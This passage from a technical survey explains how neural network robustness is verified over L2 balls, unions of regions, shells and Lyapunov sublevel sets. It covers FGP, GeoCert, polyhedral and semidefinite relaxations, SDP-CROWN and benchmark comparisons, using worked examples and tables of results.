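Fast Geometric Projections (FGP), by Fromherz and colleagues, explores the pieces in a similar way for a fixed radius but solves no quadratic programs. It replaces each facet with the hyperplane that contains it. The L2 distance from x₀ to a hyperplane a·x = b is |b − a·x₀|/‖a‖₂, which takes a dot product and a division, and a graphics processor can compute many of these at once. The distance to the hyperplane is never larger than the distance to the facet, so FGP may visit pieces the ball doesn't reach but can't miss one it does. If it runs out of pieces without finding an unsafe boundary within the radius, the ball is safe.

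If the extension of an unsafe boundary comes within the radius, FGP runs the network on the point of that hyperplane nearest the centre. If the output there is unsafe, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise FGP returns "unknown", because the real boundary might still enter the ball elsewhere. This can happen even when the region is safe. For example, the margin 1 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) of a one-input network is never below 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5 the margin is 1 − x, which would reach 0 at x = 1. With centre 0.25 and radius 1, FGP tests x = 1, where the true margin is 1, and returns "unknown". GeoCert would detect that the piece ends at 0.5 and continue its search.

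In the main running example, "unknown" cannot occur. The margin is the smallest of its four linear formulas, so every point on or beyond an extended unsafe boundary is unsafe.

Fromherz and colleagues compared FGP with GeoCert and the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 100 test images per network, with an L2 radius of 0.25 and a time limit of 120 seconds per image. The table gives each tool's median time and the number of images it decided.

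| Network | FGP | GeoCert | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 s, 95 | 10.99 s, 91 | 97.02 s, 67 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 0.174 s, 88 | 78.93 s, 58 | over 120 s, 0 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.389 s, 60 | over 120 s, 20 | over 120 s, 0 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.712 s, 60 | over 120 s, 27 | over 120 s, 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 0.057 s, 93 | over 120 s, 50 | over 120 s, 0 |

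The Fashion-MNIST network is the largest in the table but among the fastest to verify. Its training pushed both the ReLU creases and the decision boundaries away from the data, so a ball around an image touches few of the network's linear pieces. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with similar training, FGP decided all 100 images at radius 0.1, but only 27 were both correctly classified and safe, since such training reduces accuracy.

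GeoCert is much faster than the mixed-integer method in the table, although it was slower in its own paper. The two comparisons used different networks. Those of Jordan and colleagues separated only two digits and were trained in a way that kept the weights small, while the MNIST networks in the table were trained adversarially. We can't conclude much from either comparison about networks of practical size.

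FGP also works for L-infinity boxes, but it finds counterexamples less reliably there. On the smallest MNIST network, with a box of radius 0.01, GeoCert found counterexamples for five images, while FGP found none and returned "unknown" for six. A hyperplane always has a single nearest point in the L2 norm but can have several in the L-infinity norm, and FGP tests only one of them.

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) later grouped the linear pieces into a hierarchy so that GeoCert's approach needs fewer quadratic programs. Fromherz and colleagues put the gain at up to a factor of ten, compared with two to four orders of magnitude for their own method. For larger networks, research has moved to relaxations that bound the margin over the ball without examining each piece. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies one to networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

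## Bounding and approximating over an L2 ball

The exact methods for L2 balls slow down sharply on networks with more than a few hundred neurons. For larger networks, a verifier can enclose the ball in a region with flat sides, which keeps the query in linear arithmetic. It can also keep the ball and replace the network with a relaxation that gives a lower bound on the margin.

### The enclosing box

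A user whose verifier accepts only boxes can instead check the box with the same centre and radius. In the running example, the verifier then returns (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so isn't a counterexample for the disc. The user can discover this by computing the distance, but still won't know whether the disc contains a counterexample.

With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. This ratio is 28 for a 784-pixel image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

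A common shortcut in bound propagation is to use the enclosing box to choose the lines that replace the ReLUs, and the ball only in the last minimisation. In the running example, the box gives z₁ and z₂ a range of −2 to 2, and the resulting bound is 0.3 − 0.791 = −0.491. Taking the neuron ranges from the disc instead raises the bound to −0.051, as shown in an earlier section. Both bounds are too low to prove the disc safe.

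The second bound is still negative because the triangle relaxation treats the neurons separately. It allows z₁ and z₂ to reach √2 together, but on the disc

z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 2,

so the pair (z₁, z₂) stays in a disc of radius √2. The verifier has avoided a box around the inputs but has put one around the neuron values.

This loss grows with the number of neurons. For example, the sum −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(x₇₈₄) has a minimum of −28 on the unit ball, reached when every input equals 1/28. The triangle's upper line for each neuron is ½x + ½. The 784 constants contribute −392 and the linear part contributes −14, so the bound is −406.

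### Polygons around the disc

In two dimensions a few more inequalities are enough. The largest value of |x₁| + |x₂| on the disc is √2, so the disc satisfies |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.42. Adding this constraint to the box gives an octagon whose corners include (0.42, 1) and (1, 0.42). The margin is 0.09 at (0.42, 1) and larger at the other seven corners. Since the margin is concave, its minimum on the octagon is 0.09, so the disc is safe. All the numbers in this query are rational, so a solver for linear real arithmetic can prove this exactly.

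The corners of a regular polygon with k sides drawn around the unit disc are 1/cos(π/k) from the center. The running example stays safe up to a radius of 1.138, so any such polygon with seven or more sides is enough to prove the disc safe. A hexagon's corners are at 1.155, so it may fail, depending on its orientation. The closer a ball's radius is to the threshold, the more sides the polygon needs.

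Fitting a polytope directly to an L2 ball takes far too many facets in high dimensions. Suppose a polytope contains the unit ball in 784 dimensions and lies within distance 2 of the centre. Every ray from the centre must then leave the polytope through a facet within distance 2. Each facet is at least 1 away from the centre, so the ray must make an angle of at most 60° with that facet's perpendicular. At most a fraction e⁻⁹⁸ of all directions lie within 60° of a given one, so the polytope needs at least e⁹⁸ facets, which is more than 10⁴².

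### Folding the plane

Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski showed in 2001 how to avoid this growth with auxiliary variables. For a disc of radius r, their construction works as follows:

1. Add variables a ≥ |x₁| and b ≥ |x₂|. This folds the plane into its upper right quarter.
2. Rotate the point (a, b) clockwise by 45° and fold it along the horizontal axis, which leaves a sector of 45°.
3. Repeat with 22.5°, 11.25° and so on, which halves the sector each time.
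4. Require the final horizontal coordinate to be at most r.

Rotating and folding preserve the point's distance from the origin. After the last step, the point lies so close to the horizontal axis that its horizontal coordinate almost equals that distance. Each step adds two variables and a few linear constraints, and doubles the number of sides of the polygon that approximates the disc. Nine steps give a polygon with 1,024 sides, which extends beyond the disc by less than 0.0005% of the radius.

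For a ball in more dimensions, the inputs are combined in pairs. With four inputs, the constraints are

‖(x₁, x₂)‖₂ ≤ s, ‖(x₃, x₄)‖₂ ≤ t, ‖(s, t)‖₂ ≤ r,

and each has the form that the folding handles. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski named this the "tower of variables", according to *Extended Formulations in Mixed Integer Conic Quadratic Programming* (2015). A 784-pixel image needs 783 such constraints in ten levels. The errors of the levels multiply, so with 1,024 sides the total excess is about 0.005% of the radius. The encoding uses roughly 16,000 auxiliary variables, none of them binary.

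Linear solvers are more mature than cone solvers, which *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives as a reason to use such approximations. The open-source solver SCIP included the construction up to version 7, according to *An Unconditional Lower Bound for the Active-Set Method in Almost-Linear Programming* (2025).

The coefficients are sines and cosines, most of them irrational, so an exact solver can't use them directly. *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone* (2019) constructs rational versions, one of which is larger than the original only by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. The constraint matrix also becomes badly scaled as folding steps are added, and *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation* (2026) proves that one measure of this grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper conjectures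 that every polyhedral approximation of the disc has this problem, but its conjectured lower bound grows in proportion to the number of sides, so it is moderate for a polygon with a thousand sides.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations keep the squares instead of replacing them with flat sides. They collect the number 1, the inputs and the neuron values in one vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the products of two entries of v. The relation y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

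y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

These constraints, and any quadratic constraint on the input, are linear in the entries of P. The remaining difficulty is the requirement that P equal vvᵀ for some vector v. The relaxation drops this requirement and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which means wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The matrix vvᵀ satisfies this because wᵀvvᵀw = (w·v)² ≥ 0.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe the input regions in the same form:

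| Region | Quadratic constraints | Number of multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Box with n inputs | (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for each input | n |
| Polytope Cx ≤ d with k rows | (dᵢ − Cᵢ·x)(dⱼ − Cⱼ·x) ≥ 0 for each pair of rows | k(k − 1)/2 |
| Ellipsoid | 1 − ‖Ax + b‖₂² ≥ 0 | 1 |

The polytope's products are also non-negative at a point that violates every inequality, but no such point exists if the polytope is bounded and has an interior. The L2 ball is the simplest region for this method because it needs only one constraint.

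To prove safety, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the constraints by non-negative numbers and add them up. A solver searches for multipliers that make the sum rule out every forbidden output. For the disc, a proof of this kind fits in three lines:

- The first layer gives z₁² + z₂² ≤ 2.
- For each ReLU, y² = yz, so z² − y² = (z − y)² ≥ 0, and therefore y₁² + y₂² ≤ 2.
- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, y₁ + ½y₂ ≤ √1.25 · √2 = √2.5.

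The margin is therefore at least 1.8 − √2.5 ≈ 0.219, which is its true minimum.

The relaxation isn't exact in general. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, explain where the gap comes from for polytope regions. They view P as a sum of matrices, each built from its own vector. The formulation is exact if every vector has only non-negative entries, but checking this condition is intractable. If negative entries are allowed, an inequality can hold for the sum while some of the individual vectors violate it.

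Network size is the main obstacle for semidefinite methods. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) state that standard interior-point solvers need n⁶ operations and n⁴ units of memory for n neurons, which is 10¹² units of memory for 1,000 neurons. Their solver works on the dual problem and needs memory proportional to n. On L-infinity balls, it raised the share of images proved robust from 1% to 88% for an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% for a CIFAR-10 network, neither trained to be easy to verify. The method accepts any quadratic input constraint, including an L2 ball. Even so, Chiu and colleagues, who developed SDP-CROWN, consider semidefinite methods impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

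#### Second-order cones for selected pairs

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, look for a compromise between triangles and the full matrix. They start from the triangle relaxation and add variables for a few selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their main tests. Let ξ, ζ and η stand for x², z² and xz, where x is an input and z the output of a ReLU. The method requires

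ξ ≥ x², ζ ≥ z², η² ≤ ξζ,

which are all second-order cone constraints. It also adds four linear inequalities that limit η according to the ranges of x and z. With the same neuron bounds, the result is always at least as tight as the triangle relaxation, and at most as tight as the semidefinite relaxation with the same linear constraints.

On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the triangle relaxation verified 12.31% of the images, the cone relaxation 52.31% and the full semidefinite relaxation 86.15%. The cone relaxation took 0.31 minutes per image and the semidefinite one 329 minutes. Running the faster methods first and the semidefinite one only on the classes they left undecided still verified 86.15% and reduced the time to 45 minutes.

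A cone solver could also take an L2 ball as an input constraint, but all of these experiments used L-infinity balls, so they don't show how much the selected products would help on L2 balls.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN, the method of Chiu and colleagues, keeps bound propagation and changes only the constant in the linear bounds. Since ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, the sum ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ plus half of |x₁| + |x₂|. On the square, |x₁| + |x₂| can reach 2, but on the unit disc it is at most √2. The function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) therefore has the lower bound

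−½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1 on the square, and −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 0.707 on the disc.

The slopes are the same, but the offset improves from −1 to −0.707. The new bound's minimum over the disc is −√2, which is exact, while the old bound's minimum is −1.707.

The general theorem covers a whole layer. Suppose the values z entering its ReLUs lie in a ball with centre p and radius ρ, and c contains the coefficients of the ReLU outputs in the margin. For any slopes g and any λ > 0, every z in the ball satisfies

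c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h, where h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖p‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ]

and φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λpᵢ, gᵢ + λpᵢ, 0}.

A short derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in the section on polytopes:

1. Write z = u − v, where u and v are non-negative and, for each neuron, at least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is 0. Then ReLU(z) = u.
2. Inside the ball, ½λ(‖z − p‖₂² − ρ²) is at most 0, so adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can only lower the value.
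3. The result splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Either vᵢ = 0 and the neuron contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ − λpᵢ)uᵢ + ½λuᵢ², or uᵢ = 0 and it contributes (gᵢ + λpᵢ)vᵢ + ½λvᵢ². The smaller of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ).
4. Adding these minima to the constant ½λ(‖p‖₂² − ρ²) gives h.

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite relaxation that uses the same split into u and v. Its dual reduces to conditions on 2×2 matrices, which they solve by hand. The formula has one extra parameter λ per layer, compared with n² in a full semidefinite method, and gradient steps can optimise λ together with the slopes.

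When the ball is centred at the origin, the best λ gives an offset of −ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖₂, and no larger offset is valid for those slopes. With the usual slopes, the neuron-by-neuron bound uses the L1 norm of the same vector instead. The L1 norm is between 1 and √n times the L2 norm, so the offset improves by a factor of at most √n, and not at all if only one neuron can lower the margin. One sentence in the paper's experimental section has "at least" instead of "at most", which contradicts the theorem.

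In the running example, the first layer maps the disc onto a disc of radius √2 around the origin. With c = (−1, −½) and g = (−½, −¼), the offset is −√2 · ‖(½, ¼)‖₂ ≈ −0.791, so

m ≥ 1.8 − 0.791 − ½z₁ − ¼z₂ = 1.009 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂.

The minimum over the disc is 0.219, the exact value, and the verifier needs no split. The table compares the bounds for the disc.

| Method | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|
| Enclosing box throughout | −0.7 |
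| Enclosing box for the neurons, disc at the end | −0.491 |
| Neuron ranges from the disc | −0.051 |
| SDP-CROWN | 0.219 |
| True minimum | 0.219 |

In a deeper network, the method needs a ball around the values entering each layer. Its radius is the input radius multiplied by the spectral norms of all earlier weight matrices. This radius is large enough because a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLUs never increase distances.

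### Lipschitz bounds as a baseline

The same product of norms gives a simpler bound without relaxing the ReLUs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If the margin at the centre is m₀, the margin in a ball of radius ρ is at least m₀ − Lρ. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers gives a valid L. In the running example this product is √2 · √1.25, and the bound is again exactly 0.219 because the first layer only rotates the input plane and stretches it by √2.

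A Lipschitz bound, unlike SDP-CROWN, does not account for whether a neuron can lower the margin. The margin 1.8 + ReLU(z₁) + ½ReLU(z₂) is never below 1.8, but its Lipschitz bound is still 0.219. SDP-CROWN gives 1.8 with g = 0.

Chiu and colleagues compared the methods on nine networks, using the first 200 test images for each. They retrained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, because few L2 guarantees would otherwise have been possible. The table gives the share of images that each method proved safe for four of the networks, and the "Attack" column gives the accuracy under attack. α-CROWN is bound propagation with optimised slopes, β-CROWN adds branch and bound, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also add cutting planes.

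| Network | Radius | Attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 36% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% |
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 41% | 38% | 29% | 32.5% |

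On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, the Lipschitz bound verified nearly eight times as many images as the best branch-and-bound method. It takes about a second to compute for the whole network, while SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and β-CROWN took 289. The comparison was fair to the cutting-plane methods in that Chiu and colleagues gave their solver the ball itself, and the cuts therefore accounted for its shape. But the retraining favours the Lipschitz bound and SDP-CROWN, since both depend on the spectral norms. It also lowers accuracy, and the retrained MNIST MLP classifies only 79% of the digits correctly.

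SDP-CROWN verified fewer images than branch and bound on only one network in the study, the 994-neuron MLP. There, GCP-CROWN verified 41% of the images in 173 seconds each, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each. A full semidefinite method verified 53%, but took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks. A linear program with the best possible triangles and the exact ball as its input constraint verified only 9% on the same MLP. Since this program describes the input region exactly, most of the loss comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

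### Networks with large Lipschitz constants

Most networks aren't trained to have small spectral norms, so the balls around their hidden layers soon become too large to help. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the neuron values in too large a set, and functional loss comes from restricting the linear bounds over that set, for example by keeping the slopes of ordinary bound propagation.

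Geometric loss is severe when neurons are strongly correlated. For example, let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ on the unit disc. The pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN can enclose them in an ellipse with axes parallel to the coordinate axes, but that ellipse must be almost a circle of radius 1.41, which is about 20 times as wide as the true set in the narrow direction.

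The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the relation z = Wx + b as a constraint, where x lies in an ellipsoid. For an L2 ball this describes the values entering the first ReLU layer exactly. The Lagrange argument then requires a number σ that is at least the largest eigenvalue of DWᵀΛWD, where D contains the ellipsoid's half-widths and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one multiplier per neuron. Enforcing this exactly at every step would be too slow, so the method bounds the eigenvalue from above by the largest row sum of the matrix's absolute values. Rescaling the rows and columns can lower the row sums without changing the eigenvalues, so the method optimises the scaling along with the multipliers. In convolutional layers most of the entries are zero, which a graphics processor can exploit. The method also optimises the slopes freely, which reduces the functional loss.

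The table shows the share of images proved safe on five networks not trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Branch-and-bound methods had 150 seconds per image.

| Network | Radius | Attack | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 30.5% | 0% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
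| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 25% | 0% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 0% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 0% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The Lipschitz bound verified no images on these networks, although it had beaten branch and bound on most of the retrained ones. Although the affine-image constraint applied only to the first layer in these tests, affine-image SDP-CROWN without branching verified more images than every earlier method on all five networks, taking 4 to 25 seconds per image. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, its best results are still 11 to 14.5 percentage points below the accuracy under attack.

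The gains were smaller on the retrained networks from the 2025 study. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge the share rose from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branch and bound, close to the limit of 72.5%. On the MNIST MLP it rose from 32.5% to 44%, and to 49.5% with branch and bound.

The two papers' MLP results are also inconsistent. In the 2026 paper, the accuracy under attack is 50.5%, down from 54%. A sound verifier can't prove more images than survive an attack, yet the full semidefinite method proved 53% in the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper states that it uses the same networks, radii and settings, and its figures for α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz bound match the earlier ones. Either the setups differ in an unreported way or at least one of the two figures is wrong, so the semidefinite method's 53% is uncertain.

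## Unions of regions and other non-convex regions

Boxes, polytopes and L2 balls are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of their points stays inside. Many intended regions are not convex. For example, an input may lie in either of two ranges but never between them, or a rule may exclude the area around one point. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) defines the precondition as a union of bounded sets, which allows for such regions.

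If each set is a polytope, the query stays in linear real arithmetic. For the running example, take the union of the boxes A = [0, 0.4] × [0, 1] and B = [1.2, 1.6] × [0, 0.1]. An input belongs to it if

(0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.4 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1) or (1.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.6 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.1).

The "or" adds nothing new, because each ReLU already contributes one.

A union is safe exactly when every piece is safe, since any counterexample in the union lies in at least one piece. The minimum margin on the union is the smallest of the pieces' minima. In the example, the minimum of m is 0.1 on both A, at (0.4, 1), and B, at (1.6, 0.1), so the union is safe.

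### One query per piece, or one query with an "or"

With separate queries, the verifier computes neuron bounds for each box. On B, z₁ is always positive and z₂ always negative, so the margin m is linear there and the verifier computes its minimum, 0.1, exactly. On A, z₁ is never negative and z₂ ranges from −0.4 to 1. Linear bound propagation gives m ≥ 0.043 there, so neither box needs a split.

A single MILP needs a binary variable s to choose the box:

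1.2s ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.4 + 1.2s, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − 0.9s.

Setting s = 0 gives A, and s = 1 gives B. For k boxes, the encoding uses one binary variable sⱼ per box, requires these variables to add up to 1, and weights each box's limits by its variable. For general polytopes Cⱼx ≤ dⱼ, it also gives each piece its own copy xⱼ of the inputs, with Cⱼxⱼ ≤ dⱼsⱼ, and sets x to the sum of the copies. If sⱼ = 0, xⱼ must be 0, because the polytope is bounded.

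The joint query starts from weaker neuron bounds because they must hold on both boxes, so z₂ now ranges from −1.6 to 1. The relaxed problem, in which s may take any value from 0 to 1, has a minimum of −0.023. Fixing s = 0 does not change this minimum. The solver also has to either recompute the neuron bounds for A, which gives 0.043 again, or split on the second ReLU.

With a single query over the whole union, the solver encodes the network once, and a positive bound for the relaxed problem proves all pieces safe together. Separate queries repeat the encoding and check any overlap between pieces more than once, but they can run in parallel and stop at the first counterexample. The compiler described in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) can produce these separate queries from one specification, and the property then holds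 only if none of them has a solution.

The choice matters less for verifiers that run on graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. Its list of unsolved cases can start with the boxes of the union.

When a region is divided into pieces for verification, the pieces must cover the whole region. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier verification program for a model of a vertical take-off aircraft had missed parts of the intended box. The corrected program no longer succeeded on that model.

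### The two boxes of ACAS Xu property 6

The sixth of the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues checked states that the network should advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Its input region is

- distance from 12,000 to 62,000 feet;
- direction of the intruder from 0.7 to 3.141592 radians, or from −3.141592 to −0.7;
- heading of the intruder from −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians, which is almost exactly opposite to the system's own aircraft;
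- own speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200.

The angle is 0 straight ahead and positive to the left, so the region leaves out a sector of 0.7 radians, or about 40 degrees, on either side of the nose. The remaining directions form one connected arc in physical space, because π and −π both mean straight behind. But the network receives the angle as an ordinary number, so the arc becomes two intervals at opposite ends of the input range.

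Reluplex starts from constraints joined by "and", so the "or" between the two boxes of property 6 has to be split into two cases before the search begins. Reluplex proved the property for one network in 180,288 seconds, about 50 hours, with 548,496 case splits. Property 10, which has a single box and also concerns one network, took about 5.5 hours. The second box alone can't account for this ninefold difference, and property 6 also has much wider ranges for distance and speed.

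### Alternatives on several inputs

If d inputs each have k alternative intervals, the region consists of kᵈ boxes. Ten inputs with three intervals each give 59,049 boxes, and 784 pixels with two intervals each give 2⁷⁸⁴. A single query can describe the region without listing the boxes. For the ten-input region, it needs ten "or" constraints, one per input. An MILP encoding needs 30 binary variables, one per interval.

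Verification can still be hard when the region has a short encoding. Suppose every input must be 0 or 1, and the network has no ReLUs and computes a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ with whole-number weights. Deciding whether the output can equal a given number t is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. If the inputs may also take any value between 0 and 1, the same question is a simple linear program.

Gaps between intervals don't tighten the bounds from bound propagation until the verifier splits the input at a gap and shrinks each half to the gap's edge. This is because a linear function's minimum over several intervals is at the outer end of the first or last one, so it equals the minimum over the interval that encloses them all.

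### One enclosing region

A user can avoid the "or" by checking one convex region that contains every piece. As with the box around an L2 ball, a counterexample may then lie outside the intended region.

The smallest box around A and B is [0, 1.6] × [0, 1]. It contains (1.6, 1), where the margin is −0.8, so the verifier reports "unsafe" although A and B are both safe.

For property 6, the enclosing box adds the sector straight ahead, where the two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second. At that speed, aircraft 12,000 feet apart would meet in five seconds. A warning may well be the right advice there, but the query would count it as a violation.

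The smallest convex region that contains A and B, their convex hull, is much tighter than the box. It needs only one more constraint, 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5.2, which passes through (0.4, 1) and (1.6, 0.1). The minimum margin on the hull is 0.1, the same as on the union, because m is concave and every corner of the hull is a corner of A or B. With other margins the hull can fail. For example, |x₁ − 0.8| − 0.3 is at least 0.1 on both boxes but −0.3 at x₁ = 0.8, which lies in the hull. (A later section covers the hull of an L1 and an L-infinity ball.)

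Akinwande and colleagues make a similar trade when verifying a controller together with the physical system it steers. Earlier solvers enclosed each nonlinear function in the system's dynamics in a union of polytopes and encoded the union as an MILP, which doesn't scale to large networks. Their method replaces each union with one pair of linear bounds over a box and splits the box where the bounds are too loose. If the slopes stay fixed, a split never loosens the enclosure, and it tightens the enclosure whenever a bound's offset improves on either half.

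### Shells

A shell is the region r ≤ ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ R, a ball with a smaller ball removed from its centre. For linear norms, the shell is a union of polytopes, one for each facet of the hole. A box-shaped hole gives 2n pieces, because at least one of the n inputs must be at least r above or below its value at the centre. An L1 hole gives 2ⁿ pieces.

An L2 shell has a curved hole. The outer constraint is convex, but the inner one is not, because two points on opposite sides of the hole can satisfy it while their midpoint does not.

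The margin |x₁| + |x₂| − 0.5 from the section on L1 balls is negative at the origin, so the full disc ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 is unsafe. On the shell 0.6 ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1, |x₁| + |x₂| is at least ‖x‖₂, which is at least 0.6, so the minimum margin is 0.1 and the shell is safe.

To prove this piece by piece, a verifier fixes the activation pattern. The forbidden inputs then form a polyhedron U, which it can limit to the box around the outer ball. In the quarter where both inputs are non-negative, U is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The check has three steps:

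1. Find the point of U nearest to the centre. If it is farther away than R, this pattern has no counterexample.
2. If its distance is between r and R, it is a counterexample.
3. If it is closer than r, find the point of U farthest from the centre. If that point is at distance r or more, the line between the two points crosses the shell and contains a counterexample. Otherwise there is none.

In the example, the nearest point is the origin and the farthest points are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), at distance 0.5, so the triangle doesn't reach the shell.

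Step 1 is the convex quadratic program from the section on L2 balls. Step 3 maximises a norm over a convex set. The maximum is always at a corner, but many corners can be local maxima, so a solver that moves uphill may stop at one that is not the global maximum.

The maximisation is hard even without ReLUs. Suppose a linear network outputs its inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, and an output is forbidden if every xᵢ is between −1 and 1 and the sum is 0. The input region is the shell of points whose squared distance from the origin is between n and n + 1. If every input is between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most n, and it equals n only when every input is −1 or 1. The signs of the inputs in a counterexample therefore split the numbers aᵢ into two groups with equal sums. For (1, 2, 3), one counterexample is (1, 1, −1), and for (1, 2, 4) there is none. Deciding whether such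 a split exists is NP-complete.

The query is still in NP if the weights, x₀, r² and R² are rational. A certificate consists of the activation pattern and one corner of U at distance r or more, and step 1 takes polynomial time.

Solvers replace the inner constraint with linear ones and split the input ranges. For x between l and u, x² is at most (l + u)x − lu. On the box from −1 to 1, this gives x² ≤ 1, so the relaxed constraint excludes nothing. The triangle lies in [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], where the same bound gives x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂). The inner constraint then implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.72, which contradicts x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 in the triangle.

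### Sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function

A sublevel set of a function V contains every x with V(x) ≤ c, for some constant c. Such sets are common in controller verification, where the input x is the state of a physical system, such as its position and speed. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the target state and positive elsewhere. If the system can't leave a region, and V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step within it, the system converges to the target.

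Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic V, whose sublevel sets are ellipsoids, or one based on a neural network. If that network uses ReLUs, its sublevel set is a union of polytopes, potentially one per activation pattern. Listing them is unnecessary, because extra layers can compute V(x) as another output. The verifier then checks, for every state in an enclosing box, that

(V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ,

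where ρ is the level that limits the region. This moves the region's constraint to the output, as the section on polytopes did for the pentagon.

The disc in the running example is the set where V(x) = x₁² + x₂² is at most 1, so the verifier can discard any box on which m > 0 or V > 1. The table gives exact minima for three boxes.

| Box | Minimum of m | Minimum of V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.75] × [0.5, 0.75] | 0.3 | 0.5 | discard, because m > 0 |
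| [0.75, 1] × [0.75, 1] | −0.2 | 1.125 | discard, because V > 1 |
| [0.5, 0.75] × [0.75, 1] | −0.075 | 0.8125 | split again |

The second box contains the forbidden point (1, 1), but that point lies outside the disc. Only boxes that cross the disc's edge near forbidden inputs need more splits.

Earlier methods instead required V to fall on the whole enclosing box and then took the largest sublevel set inside it. Yang and colleagues reported that, for a quadrotor drone model, an attack could always find violations of this stricter condition during training. With the "or", α,β-CROWN proved the controller stable in 1.1 hours. A harder version, in which the controller must estimate the state from distance measurements, took 8.9 hours.

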